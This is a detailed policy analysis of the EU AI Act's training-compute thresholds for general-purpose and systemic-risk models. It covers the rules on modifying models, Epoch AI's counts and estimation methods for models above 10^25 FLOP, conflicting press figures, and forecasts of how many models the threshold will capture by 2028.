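A developer has to know whether a model is general-purpose before asking whether it poses systemic risk. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general enough, but it does not define "large". The Commission replaced both conditions with a single one based on compute, because compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data.

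The AI Office first proposed 10^22 FLOP for models that can generate text or images. By the formula, a billion-parameter model reaches that figure after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The final guidelines raised it to 10^23, or about 17 trillion tokens for a model of that size. The Commission explains in a footnote that universities or research non-profits had trained several of the smaller models behind the first figure only for research, and that it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

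The eight models in the new set range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It meets the compute condition though it is smaller than the models that Recital 98 describes. The tenfold increase therefore reflects both a different choice of examples and the very large datasets that companies now use to train small models.

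The final criterion also requires that a model can generate language as text or audio, images from text, or video from text. The European Commission gives language the widest scope because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It describes the criterion as indicative and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP could be one. The draft also listed a model trained only on computer code as a likely exception, on the grounds that coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final text omits that example and classes code as a kind of text.

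The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models trained with this much compute and 126 more that might have been. The indicator therefore brings hundreds of models under the basic duties, though that count ignores the exceptions.

The Commission also counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating parameters. This excludes compute used to generate synthetic data, which does count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

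### When a company modifies someone else's model

Companies often train a finished model further on their own material. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Without this limit, a hospital that adapted an open model to its discharge letters would have to meet duties written for AI laboratories. The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

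For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. A company would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens to use that much. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a substantial amount of text, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly five thousand times less.

The draft had used fixed amounts, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. The Commission switched to a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would have treated two companies differently for making the same change to models of different sizes.

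The fixed limits still apply as a fallback for companies that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other models it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modifier can therefore face a lower limit when the original provider keeps its compute figure secret. For example, if a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its provider has published that figure, a modifier can use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before the indicator applies. If the figure is secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the limit is one-fiftieth of that.

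A company that modifies a systemic-risk model and passes the compute limit becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and carry out the stricter duties. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the company only has to document its own changes and training data and meet the related copyright duties.

The AI Office assumed in April 2025 that "few or no" modifications reached the limit for systemic-risk models, and that none had yet changed systemic risk significantly. In the final guidelines, the European Commission calls the rule primarily forward-looking and expects more modifiers to come under it as they use more compute. It says in its later questions and answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. None of these documents gives a count of modifications, but the Llama figures make it plausible that ordinary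 fine-tuning rarely brings a modifier under the rule.

Under the draft guidelines, if a company modified a model below 10^25 FLOP and knew, or should have known, that its own training brought the combined total above the threshold, the AI Office would have presumed it to be the provider of a systemic-risk model. The final text has no such test for modifications that use a third or less of the original model's training compute. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The first company never crossed the threshold, and the second is not a provider by the compute indicator. This gap exists for original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that the second company had changed the model significantly, since compute is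 only an indication, or it could designate the model as having systemic risk.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also points out that the guidelines do not specify whether one company's successive modifications count together toward the one-third limit. A company that trained a model further in three rounds, each using 20% of the original compute, would exceed the limit if the rounds were added together, for a total of 60%, but not if each were counted separately.

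### Whether the guidelines have changed

The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as soon as experience or technical developments make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. In May 2026 the download page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. A law firm's update on Mondaq dates the guidelines' publication to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the day and month match the original and the update describes no new content. The AI Office has since added a question-and-answer document, which covers the compute thresholds and the modification of models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. No revised method of counting compute is publicly known.

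## How many models have crossed the threshold

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models. Epoch lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that were probably below that figure but that it could not rule out. The list stops in mid-2025. The page still gave the same total in November 2026, but developers had released more large models by then, so the true number was almost certainly higher.

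### The count from 2023 to mid-2025

Epoch's list of 33 models gives a rough history by release date. Four came out in 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra), which matches Hacker's count at the time. Another 17 followed in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch AI's data to estimate that about 30 models had crossed the threshold by April 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the number at "over 30" in June 2025.

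| Date | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | Epoch AI's list, sorted by release date |
| End of July 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI's list, sorted by release date |
| End of 2024 | 21 | Epoch AI's list, sorted by release date |
| April 2025 | about 30 | Kumar and Manning |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | Epoch AI |

The counts in the first three rows rely on hindsight. Someone counting in July 2024 would have found fewer than 15 models, because most developers had not published their training compute and Epoch made many of its estimates later. According to Epoch's notes on the 33 models, only Inflection-2's total comes directly from the developer's announcement.

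Epoch also revises its estimates. Kumar and Manning found two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. The later list also has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Opus 4 until May, so Epoch must have lowered its estimate for one of the April models or removed that model from the list.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models is out of date. It omits xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch named in September 2026 as the largest known training run. Epoch put that run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Epoch also reports that its database grew from over 3,000 models in September 2025 to over 3,600 in October 2026.

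Epoch estimates that companies announced roughly two models above the threshold every month during 2024. The same pace from June 2025 to November 2026 would have added about 34 models and brought the total to 67. This is an extrapolation, and the pace may well have changed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the months after April 2026.

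### Two conflicting figures for spring 2026

In spring 2026, the website Tech Jack Solutions published two articles with very different totals, both credited to Epoch. One, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, gives 12 "notable" models and cites an April 2026 "Frontier Compute Report". The other, *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled*, gives more than 30 and cites an Epoch update of 7 May, as reported by another outlet, The Wire. It says it cannot confirm how quickly the number rose.

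The figure of 12 cannot be a full count, because Epoch had named 33 models ten months earlier. A cumulative total falls only if someone revises the estimates behind it, and Epoch's page shows no revision on that scale. The word "notable" cannot explain the difference either. A development cost of more than a million dollars is enough for Epoch to treat a model as notable, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions, so practically every model above the threshold qualifies.

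The 33 models come from exactly 12 developers, so someone may have reported the number of developers as the number of models. The article does not confirm this, and Epoch's pages about its model data do not mention the report the article cites.

"More than 30" probably comes from Epoch, but it matches Epoch's figure for June 2025, so the May article most likely presents an old total as a new one. The article also cites Epoch for the claim that AI compute grew about 44-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, whereas Epoch's own figure for frontier language models is about fivefold a year since 2020. Three years of 44-fold growth would multiply compute by 85,000, taking a developer from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 1.8 × 10^30, some 3,600 times the compute of Grok 4.

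The 44 may come from DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*. This third-party description of the database reports that the median model's compute rose 44-fold between 2023 and 2024. The supposed doubling in spring 2026 therefore has no sound basis, and neither article updates the mid-2025 count.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

To find candidates, Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies it knew had enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For other developers, it searched public benchmarks for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models already known to be above the threshold. For Chinese models, it searched Chinese leaderboards and used a lower cutoff, including any model that scored above those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP.

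Epoch then estimates each candidate's compute. If the developer has published the model's size and amount of training data, or the number of chips and the training time, Epoch can use the same two formulas as the Commission's guidelines. Otherwise it looks for indirect evidence such as cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. For Mistral Large, Epoch combined the known training cost with the price the French cloud company Scaleway charged for chips.

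When there is too little of either kind of evidence, Epoch works backwards from test results:

1. It collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. It leaves out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 series, because newer models get better results from the same compute.
3. It reads off the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark and takes the median.

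Epoch tested this method by hiding the known training compute of several models and estimating it from their benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method wrongly placed two models above the threshold. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 to train, and 2.0 × 10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which took 6.3 × 10^24. It did not wrongly place any model below the threshold, but only one model in the test, Llama 3.1 405B, was truly above it. On this small sample, benchmark estimates are more likely to wrongly add models to the list than to leave them off.

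Video generators lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch compared them by quality. Meta had reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its video model Movie Gen. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had more than enough chips to pass the threshold. Epoch therefore put both models on the list without a FLOP figure. It found no image generator that it believed exceeded the threshold.

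### How firm the 33 are

Epoch grades the evidence for nine of the 33 models as "high-precision", for 14 as "low-precision" and for 10 as "speculative". Eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate, among them GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch includes these eight because they perform at least as well as models above the threshold and their developers had enough hardware to exceed it.

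Epoch expects a "speculative" figure in its wider database to be correct only to within a factor of 30. Applied literally to Claude Sonnet 4, which Epoch estimates at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that margin would give a range of 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Other evidence can narrow such a range. Epoch thinks the larger Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because its training run was almost certainly bigger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

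Counting only the high-precision estimates gives nine models. Adding all 22 models that Epoch could not rule out to the 33 gives 55. DataHub's *API Access* lists separate fields in the dataset for models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and those that may be.

Even among the nine, Inflection-2 is a borderline case. Inflection AI reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. Epoch's list includes models at that figure, but the Act's presumption applies only above it, so whether Inflection-2 exceeds the Act's threshold depends on how the figure was rounded.

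### Why closed models from 2026 often have no estimate

Missing compute figures have long made these counts uncertain. When Epoch AI began tracking large models in 2024, it identified 81 above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the Act's threshold (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models*). Another 86 might have been above it but lacked confirmed training details. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023 had a known compute value.

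Training compute is even harder to estimate for the newest closed models, partly because developers disclose less about their data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that competition has made them more secretive about it. Outsiders who don't know how much data a model was trained on cannot use the formula that multiplies that amount by the number of parameters.

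Benchmark scores have also become a less reliable way to estimate training compute. Epoch does not use them for "reasoning" models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before answering, so a high score may reflect that compute as much as the training. Epoch also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores, because the model was newer than those used to fit the curves. More efficient training would have made the estimate too high.

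High scores also make compute harder to estimate because the S-shaped curve flattens towards the top. On a standard logistic curve, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated logarithm of compute almost three times as far at a score of 90% as at 50%, and more than eight times as far at 97%. A near-perfect score is therefore consistent with a very wide range of compute.

It can be fairly clear that a model is above the threshold even when its exact training compute is uncertain. If training Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a flagship model from the same company a year later is very probably above 10^25 too. The uncertainty matters most for smaller and cheaper models, whose compute may be close to the threshold.

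### Models on both sides of the line

In the table, "disclosed" means the developer published the compute total, and "calculated" means Epoch worked it out from published details such as model size and training data. The other figures are outside estimates. The threshold is 1.0.

| Model | Developer | Date | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | Estimated from chips and time |
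| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 | Disclosed |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 | Estimated from cost |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 0.63 | Calculated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 | Calculated |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | July 2024 | 2.1 | Estimated from several clues |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 0.79 | Calculated |
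| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 46 | Estimated from chips and time |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 15 | Estimated, speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 50 | Estimated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2026 | No figure on Epoch's list | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | No figure on Epoch's list | None |

Mistral AI, based in Paris, is the only developer from the European Union among the 12 on Epoch's list. Epoch estimates that its first entry, Mistral Large, is only 10% above the threshold, based on a cost and a price per chip-hour. If Mistral had paid 10% more per chip-hour than Epoch assumed, the same money would have bought only 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 has more room for error, but the model would still fall below the threshold if the estimate were five times too high, the worst case for the benchmark method. Organisations in the EU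 had developed 45 models above 10^23 FLOP by September 2025, so on these figures very few European models are in the stricter tier.

The table also shows that a small difference in compute can put two models on opposite sides of the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B and Mistral Large differ by a factor of 1.4, less than the average error of the benchmark method. Later fine-tuning could in principle push a model like Qwen-2.5 over the threshold, but in 2024 it usually used too little compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and at up to 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Another 14% would bring Qwen-2.5 72B only to 0.90 on the table's scale.

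### Models, versions and developers

The total also depends on whether one counts training runs, versions or developers. Meta's Llama 3 family came in three main sizes, which took about 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. All three are above the 10^23 indicator for a general-purpose model, but only the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, is above the systemic-risk threshold. It counts as one training run but at least two versions, because Meta published both a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. The number of versions is far larger if it includes those that other companies and hobbyists have fine-tuned. The number of developers is still one if only Meta, which trained the original, is counted.

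Epoch counts Llama 3.1 405B once. It expected that the Act would not cover a fine-tuned version separately unless fine-tuning significantly changed the original model's risk. The Commission's guidelines treat fine-tuned versions in much the same way.

Epoch applies this less consistently to reasoning models. In its May 2025 projections, it counted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. But its list of 33 has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, even though it says OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built both on GPT-4o itself, which outsiders can't confirm, those three entries are one training run and the total falls to 31.

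The number of developers is much smaller and steadier than the number of models. OpenAI accounts for eight of the 33 entries and Google for six. When a company that already has a model in the tier adds another, the number of models rises, but the number of companies the AI Office must supervise does not. Many duties still apply to each model, so the regulator's workload depends on both numbers.

### Models on the EU market and models notified to the AI Office

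Epoch's list covers models worldwide, but the Act applies only to those on the EU market. Four of the list's entries are Chinese, from ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Huawei, and one belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco. If none of these five were available in the EU, 28 would remain. Also excluding Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch listed it, would leave 27. These counts are illustrative and depend on assumptions about each company's sales.

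Kumar and Manning warn that their count is not the number of models within the Act's scope. Some models may be available only outside the EU, and the rules might discourage companies from releasing others in the EU. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's later guidelines generally include them, which supports counting Sora and the two Veo models. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that modify a model and may become providers themselves.

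Every released model on Epoch's list came out before 2 August 2025, so any that were on the EU market by then are still in their grace period. The models that must already meet the systemic-risk duties were released after the period the list covers.

The number of notifications could differ from all of these totals. Providers notify the AI Office in advance, so it can learn of a model months before the public does, and the model may never reach the market. The AI Office's files can also lack a model that is still in the grace period or whose provider underestimated its compute. It is not publicly known whether Meta has notified the AI Office of Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch cannot determine this with its methods. Outsiders cannot check their estimates against the notifications because they have no official list to consult.

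### The information requests of August 2026

According to news reports, "more than 30" companies received the AI Office's first information requests in August 2026. This is not the number of providers in the stricter tier, and its similarity to Epoch's count of models, which is also in the thirties, is a coincidence.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. Providers must publish that summary even for models far below 10^25 FLOP. When Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries in March 2026, they found five to review, including those for Hugging Face's small SmolLM model and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI,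 Google and xAI had published none. A missing summary therefore doesn't show which tier a company's model is in.

Other reports use the same number for a different group. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports the Commission's statement of 1 September that it had contacted more than thirty companies about model safety and copyright. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also gives more than 30 for requests on both subjects. By October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) was describing the replies of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, as concerning their safety and security measures.

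Mondaq's account is the most specific, but it is only a law firm's summary. Under either account, the number is not a count of providers in the stricter tier, because it covers either missing summaries alone, which concern the basic duties, or summaries and safety together, which mixes the two tiers. Even the number of safety requests would not show how many providers are in the stricter tier, because the AI Office had no obligation to write to all of them.

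The requests do show that the AI Office distinguishes between the tiers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office must therefore have had some idea of which companies to ask, but Mätzler does not say how many there were. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes the recipients of the security questions only as "leading AI labs".

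The signatories of the code of practice are another imperfect guide. One chapter of the code is meant specifically for providers of systemic-risk models, but signing is voluntary, so the signatories can include companies without such a model and exclude companies that have one. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, but Microsoft has no model on Epoch's list.

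The list of 33 gives a rough estimate of the number of providers. Excluding the three Chinese developers and Aramco leaves eight of its 12 developers: Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This estimate dates from mid-2025 and assumes that all eight offer their large models in the EU. It may be too low, because the Chinese companies that received requests in August 2026 evidently fell within the AI Office's remit, and some may have models above the threshold.

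## The prediction that it would capture too many models

On 28 March 2024, Jack Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated" when it drafted the law. He had calculated that renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million, and he believed that many companies had already spent more than that on a single training run. He added that governments would need to hire people who could interpret test results for all these models. Clark had an interest in the matter, since his company, Anthropic, had released Claude 3 Opus that month, and outside estimates later put its training compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

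Others had similar worries. In October 2023, before negotiators had settled on a number, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against "too many overlapping layers" of obligations and recommended dropping a planned tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google objected to the tiers themselves and did not forecast how many models they would cover. Three weeks before Clark wrote, *The European Union AI Act* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, suggested that the threshold might eventually capture all new large models. It also said that no model then available had reached the threshold, although its own footnote put GPT-4 at twice that level.

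By spring 2025 the Commission was saying much the same. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that "large numbers of models" had probably been trained with more compute than the threshold, and that the figure should be adjusted over time. He added that frontier capabilities could also be reached with less compute, which suggests the threshold could miss some capable models too. A few months later, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than the legislators had intended. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had also urged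 an update.

These critics share an argument, though few set out all of it. As computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, more developers and more models pass a fixed threshold. Many of those models are far behind the best ones, so supervising them costs companies and the AI Office more than the public gains in safety. Each claim could be true without the next. The number of models above the threshold could grow because the leading companies release more of them, in which case few would be weak. Weak models might also be cheap to supervise.

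### What 10^25 FLOP costs

A developer would need about $14 million to rent enough computing power to reach the threshold. This assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and about 7 million chip-hours, which is how long 10^25 FLOP takes at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

Clark calculated half as many chip-hours because he used the H100's 8-bit speed. He also did the calculation for the older A100, which lacks that 8-bit mode, assuming 60% utilisation and a rent of 80 cents. His A100 figures were for 10^26 FLOP, so the table divides them by ten.

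| Chip and precision | Utilisation | Chip-hours (millions) | Rent per hour | Cost | Cost with 50% for failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit (Clark) | 40% | 3.5 | $2.00 | $7 million | $10 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 7.0 | $2.00 | $14 million | $21 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | 14.0 | $2.00 | $28 million | $42 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 7.0 | $4.00 | $28 million | $42 million |
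| A100, 16-bit (Clark) | 60% | 14.8 | $0.80 | $12 million | $18 million |

Rents vary with supply and contract length, and each extra dollar an hour adds $7 million to the cost in the 16-bit calculation at 40% utilisation. Even at $10 an hour, five times Clark's assumption, renting the chips would cost $70 million. That is a lot for a university, but a well-funded start-up could afford it, so Clark's conclusion does not depend on his choice of price or precision.

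Buying the chips costs more at the outset, but the owner can use them again for the next model. A developer needs about 2,900 H100s to finish 7 million chip-hours in 100 days. Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 in 2023 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, so the cluster would cost between $70 million and $140 million.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and only a small part from cheaper chips. Epoch AI projects that each year computing speed per dollar will improve about 1.3-fold, spending on hardware for the largest training run will triple, and the length of that run will grow by about 13%. Multiplying the three gives growth of about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6-fold.

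If chip rental prices fell in line with Epoch's price trend, the $14 million training run of 2023 would cost about $3.8 million in 2028 and about $1 million in 2033. Small laboratories are therefore unlikely to cross the threshold soon just because chips get cheaper, since a company would still have to decide to spend millions on one model.

### Projections to the end of 2028

The most direct test of the forecast is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from April 2025. Their historical record was the 2017 to 2023 portion of Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which they considered the most comprehensive one publicly available. For each year from 2024 to 2028, they modelled scenarios for how new models would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. The count depends on both how much compute developers use in total and how evenly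 they spread it across models, since the same amount could train one very large model or a dozen that each just pass 10^25 FLOP.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The paper also projected that the number of new models above a fixed threshold would rise every year, so the total would grow at an increasing rate.

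Epoch AI published its own projection a month later. It first estimated the compute of the largest training run each year, then how many notable models developers would release and how many of those would come within a factor of ten of the largest. It assumed that the compute of the remaining models would follow the distribution seen since 2010. It gave figures for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

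| Projection | Threshold | Date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The low and high figures from Epoch AI come from two scenarios. In the low one, investment levels off after developers finish the clusters already under construction, and only one or two companies keep up that level of spending. In the high one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and the largest cluster costs about a trillion dollars by 2030. Epoch's median also reaches 80 models by 2028, so it is probably about a year ahead of Kumar and Manning's. Both studies predict rapid growth, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they use the same dataset.

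Epoch's method has weaknesses that probably apply to any similar forecast. Its projected counts can change by up to a factor of two depending on which past year's mix of large and small models it uses. It counts only new training runs of notable models, so it leaves out most fine-tuned versions. But Epoch reports that the method worked fairly well when tested on past data, even for forecasts five years ahead.

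Epoch AI's list of 33 models in mid-2025 offers an early check on Kumar and Manning's forecast. Reaching their median of 165 by the end of 2028 would take another 132 models in 42 months, or slightly more than three a month. Developers added two a month in the first half of 2025, and at that pace the total would be 117, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Their median therefore requires the acceleration they predicted, and no public count is recent enough yet to show whether it has happened.

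Kumar and Manning caution that the number of models the law covers could differ from any of these totals, partly because developers may not offer every model in the EU. If five in every 33 models stayed outside the EU, as a strict reading of Epoch's list might suggest, Kumar and Manning's median would fall from 165 to 140. Models used only inside a company could raise the number again. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that are never released to the public, and outside databases omit most of these.

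### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. Covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number hardly grows because the threshold rises with the largest run. A regulator could plan for that workload, but a developer would not know the threshold until it knew how much compute its biggest competitor had used.

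By Epoch's estimates, the largest known model from December 2023 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The same rule, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, would have put it at 5 × 10^24, half the EU's figure. It would have stayed there until February 2025, when xAI's release of Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. By this measure, the EU's threshold was too high throughout 2024 and became too low when Grok-3 was released.

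The industry paper's proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered too few models. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI had a compute estimate in mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that figure. Another eight had no estimate, so the presumption would have covered between two and ten of the 33 models. It might have covered none from OpenAI or Google.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would have delayed the growth in the number of covered models by only about a year and a half. Epoch's median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, roughly as many as it found above 10^25 in mid-2025. Training compute also takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold at its rate of 4.6-fold a year.

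### Models and companies so far

Clark predicted that the EU would regulate more companies and systems than it anticipated, but the EU never published how many it anticipated. The closest thing to a baseline is from December 2023, when officials said they aimed to capture the most capable models then in existence. On Epoch's list, those were four models from three developers. Sorting the list by release date shows how the numbers of models and developers changed.

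| Date | Models above the threshold | Developers | Models per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.8 |

The prediction was right about models. The number above the threshold grew eightfold in eighteen months, and a Commission spokesperson described it as large. Clark was probably also right in guessing that Mistral Large was above the threshold. Epoch later estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although the margin of error is wide enough that the model could fall on either side.

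The result is less clear for companies. Eight developers passed the threshold for the first time in 2024, which fits Clark's expectation well. Twelve more models joined the list in the first half of 2025, but only one, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, came from a developer that was not already on it. If the four developers from China and Saudi Arabia did not offer their models in the EU, the regulator had eight companies to supervise instead of three. That is more than the officials had in mind when they chose the threshold, but still a small group.

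The growth came largely from companies that already had models above the threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and few would dispute that legislators meant to cover those three. The threshold is more likely to be too broad in covering some of the other 14, such as Aramco's Metabrain or Inflection-2.5, whose developers were not leading the field.

### How far behind the models are

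The critics also expect many of the captured models to be well behind the frontier. Compute is a rough measure of how far behind a model is. As of mid-2025, 19 of the 25 listed models with a compute estimate had used less than a tenth of the compute of Grok-3, the largest on the list.

But most of those 19 are older models that were close to the frontier when they came out. Every model on the list from 2024 used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run at the time of its release. Of the seven models from the first half of 2025 with a compute estimate, all but Pangu Ultra and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute. Compute is an imperfect measure of how close a model is to the frontier, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a thirteenth of Grok-3's compute and was among the strongest models of early 2025.

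The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the critics' claim. Until mid-2025 the threshold captured few models that were weak when released. But it captured a growing number that newer models had overtaken, and the Act has no express procedure for removing their classification. The problem should get worse if the threshold stays the same, because frontier models are trained with more and more compute. The threshold is half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, but only a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

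Whether the threshold wrongly includes a model that newer ones have surpassed depends on the law's purpose. Heim and Koessler read the Act as covering models at or above the frontier, which they placed between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2024. On that reading, the threshold has to rise as the frontier moves. But they add that if society adapts to new capabilities more slowly than developers spread them, regulators may want to leave the threshold unchanged so they can keep watching models that are no longer the best. They think it should rise once a better understanding shows that the models just above it pose little risk, which counting those models cannot show.

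### The dispute over the burden

Supervising the models in the tier could still be worth the cost even if many of them are weak. Nobody has published a measurement of either the costs or the benefits. The critics mostly point to the number of duties, while their opponents mostly point to the wealth of the companies that bear them.

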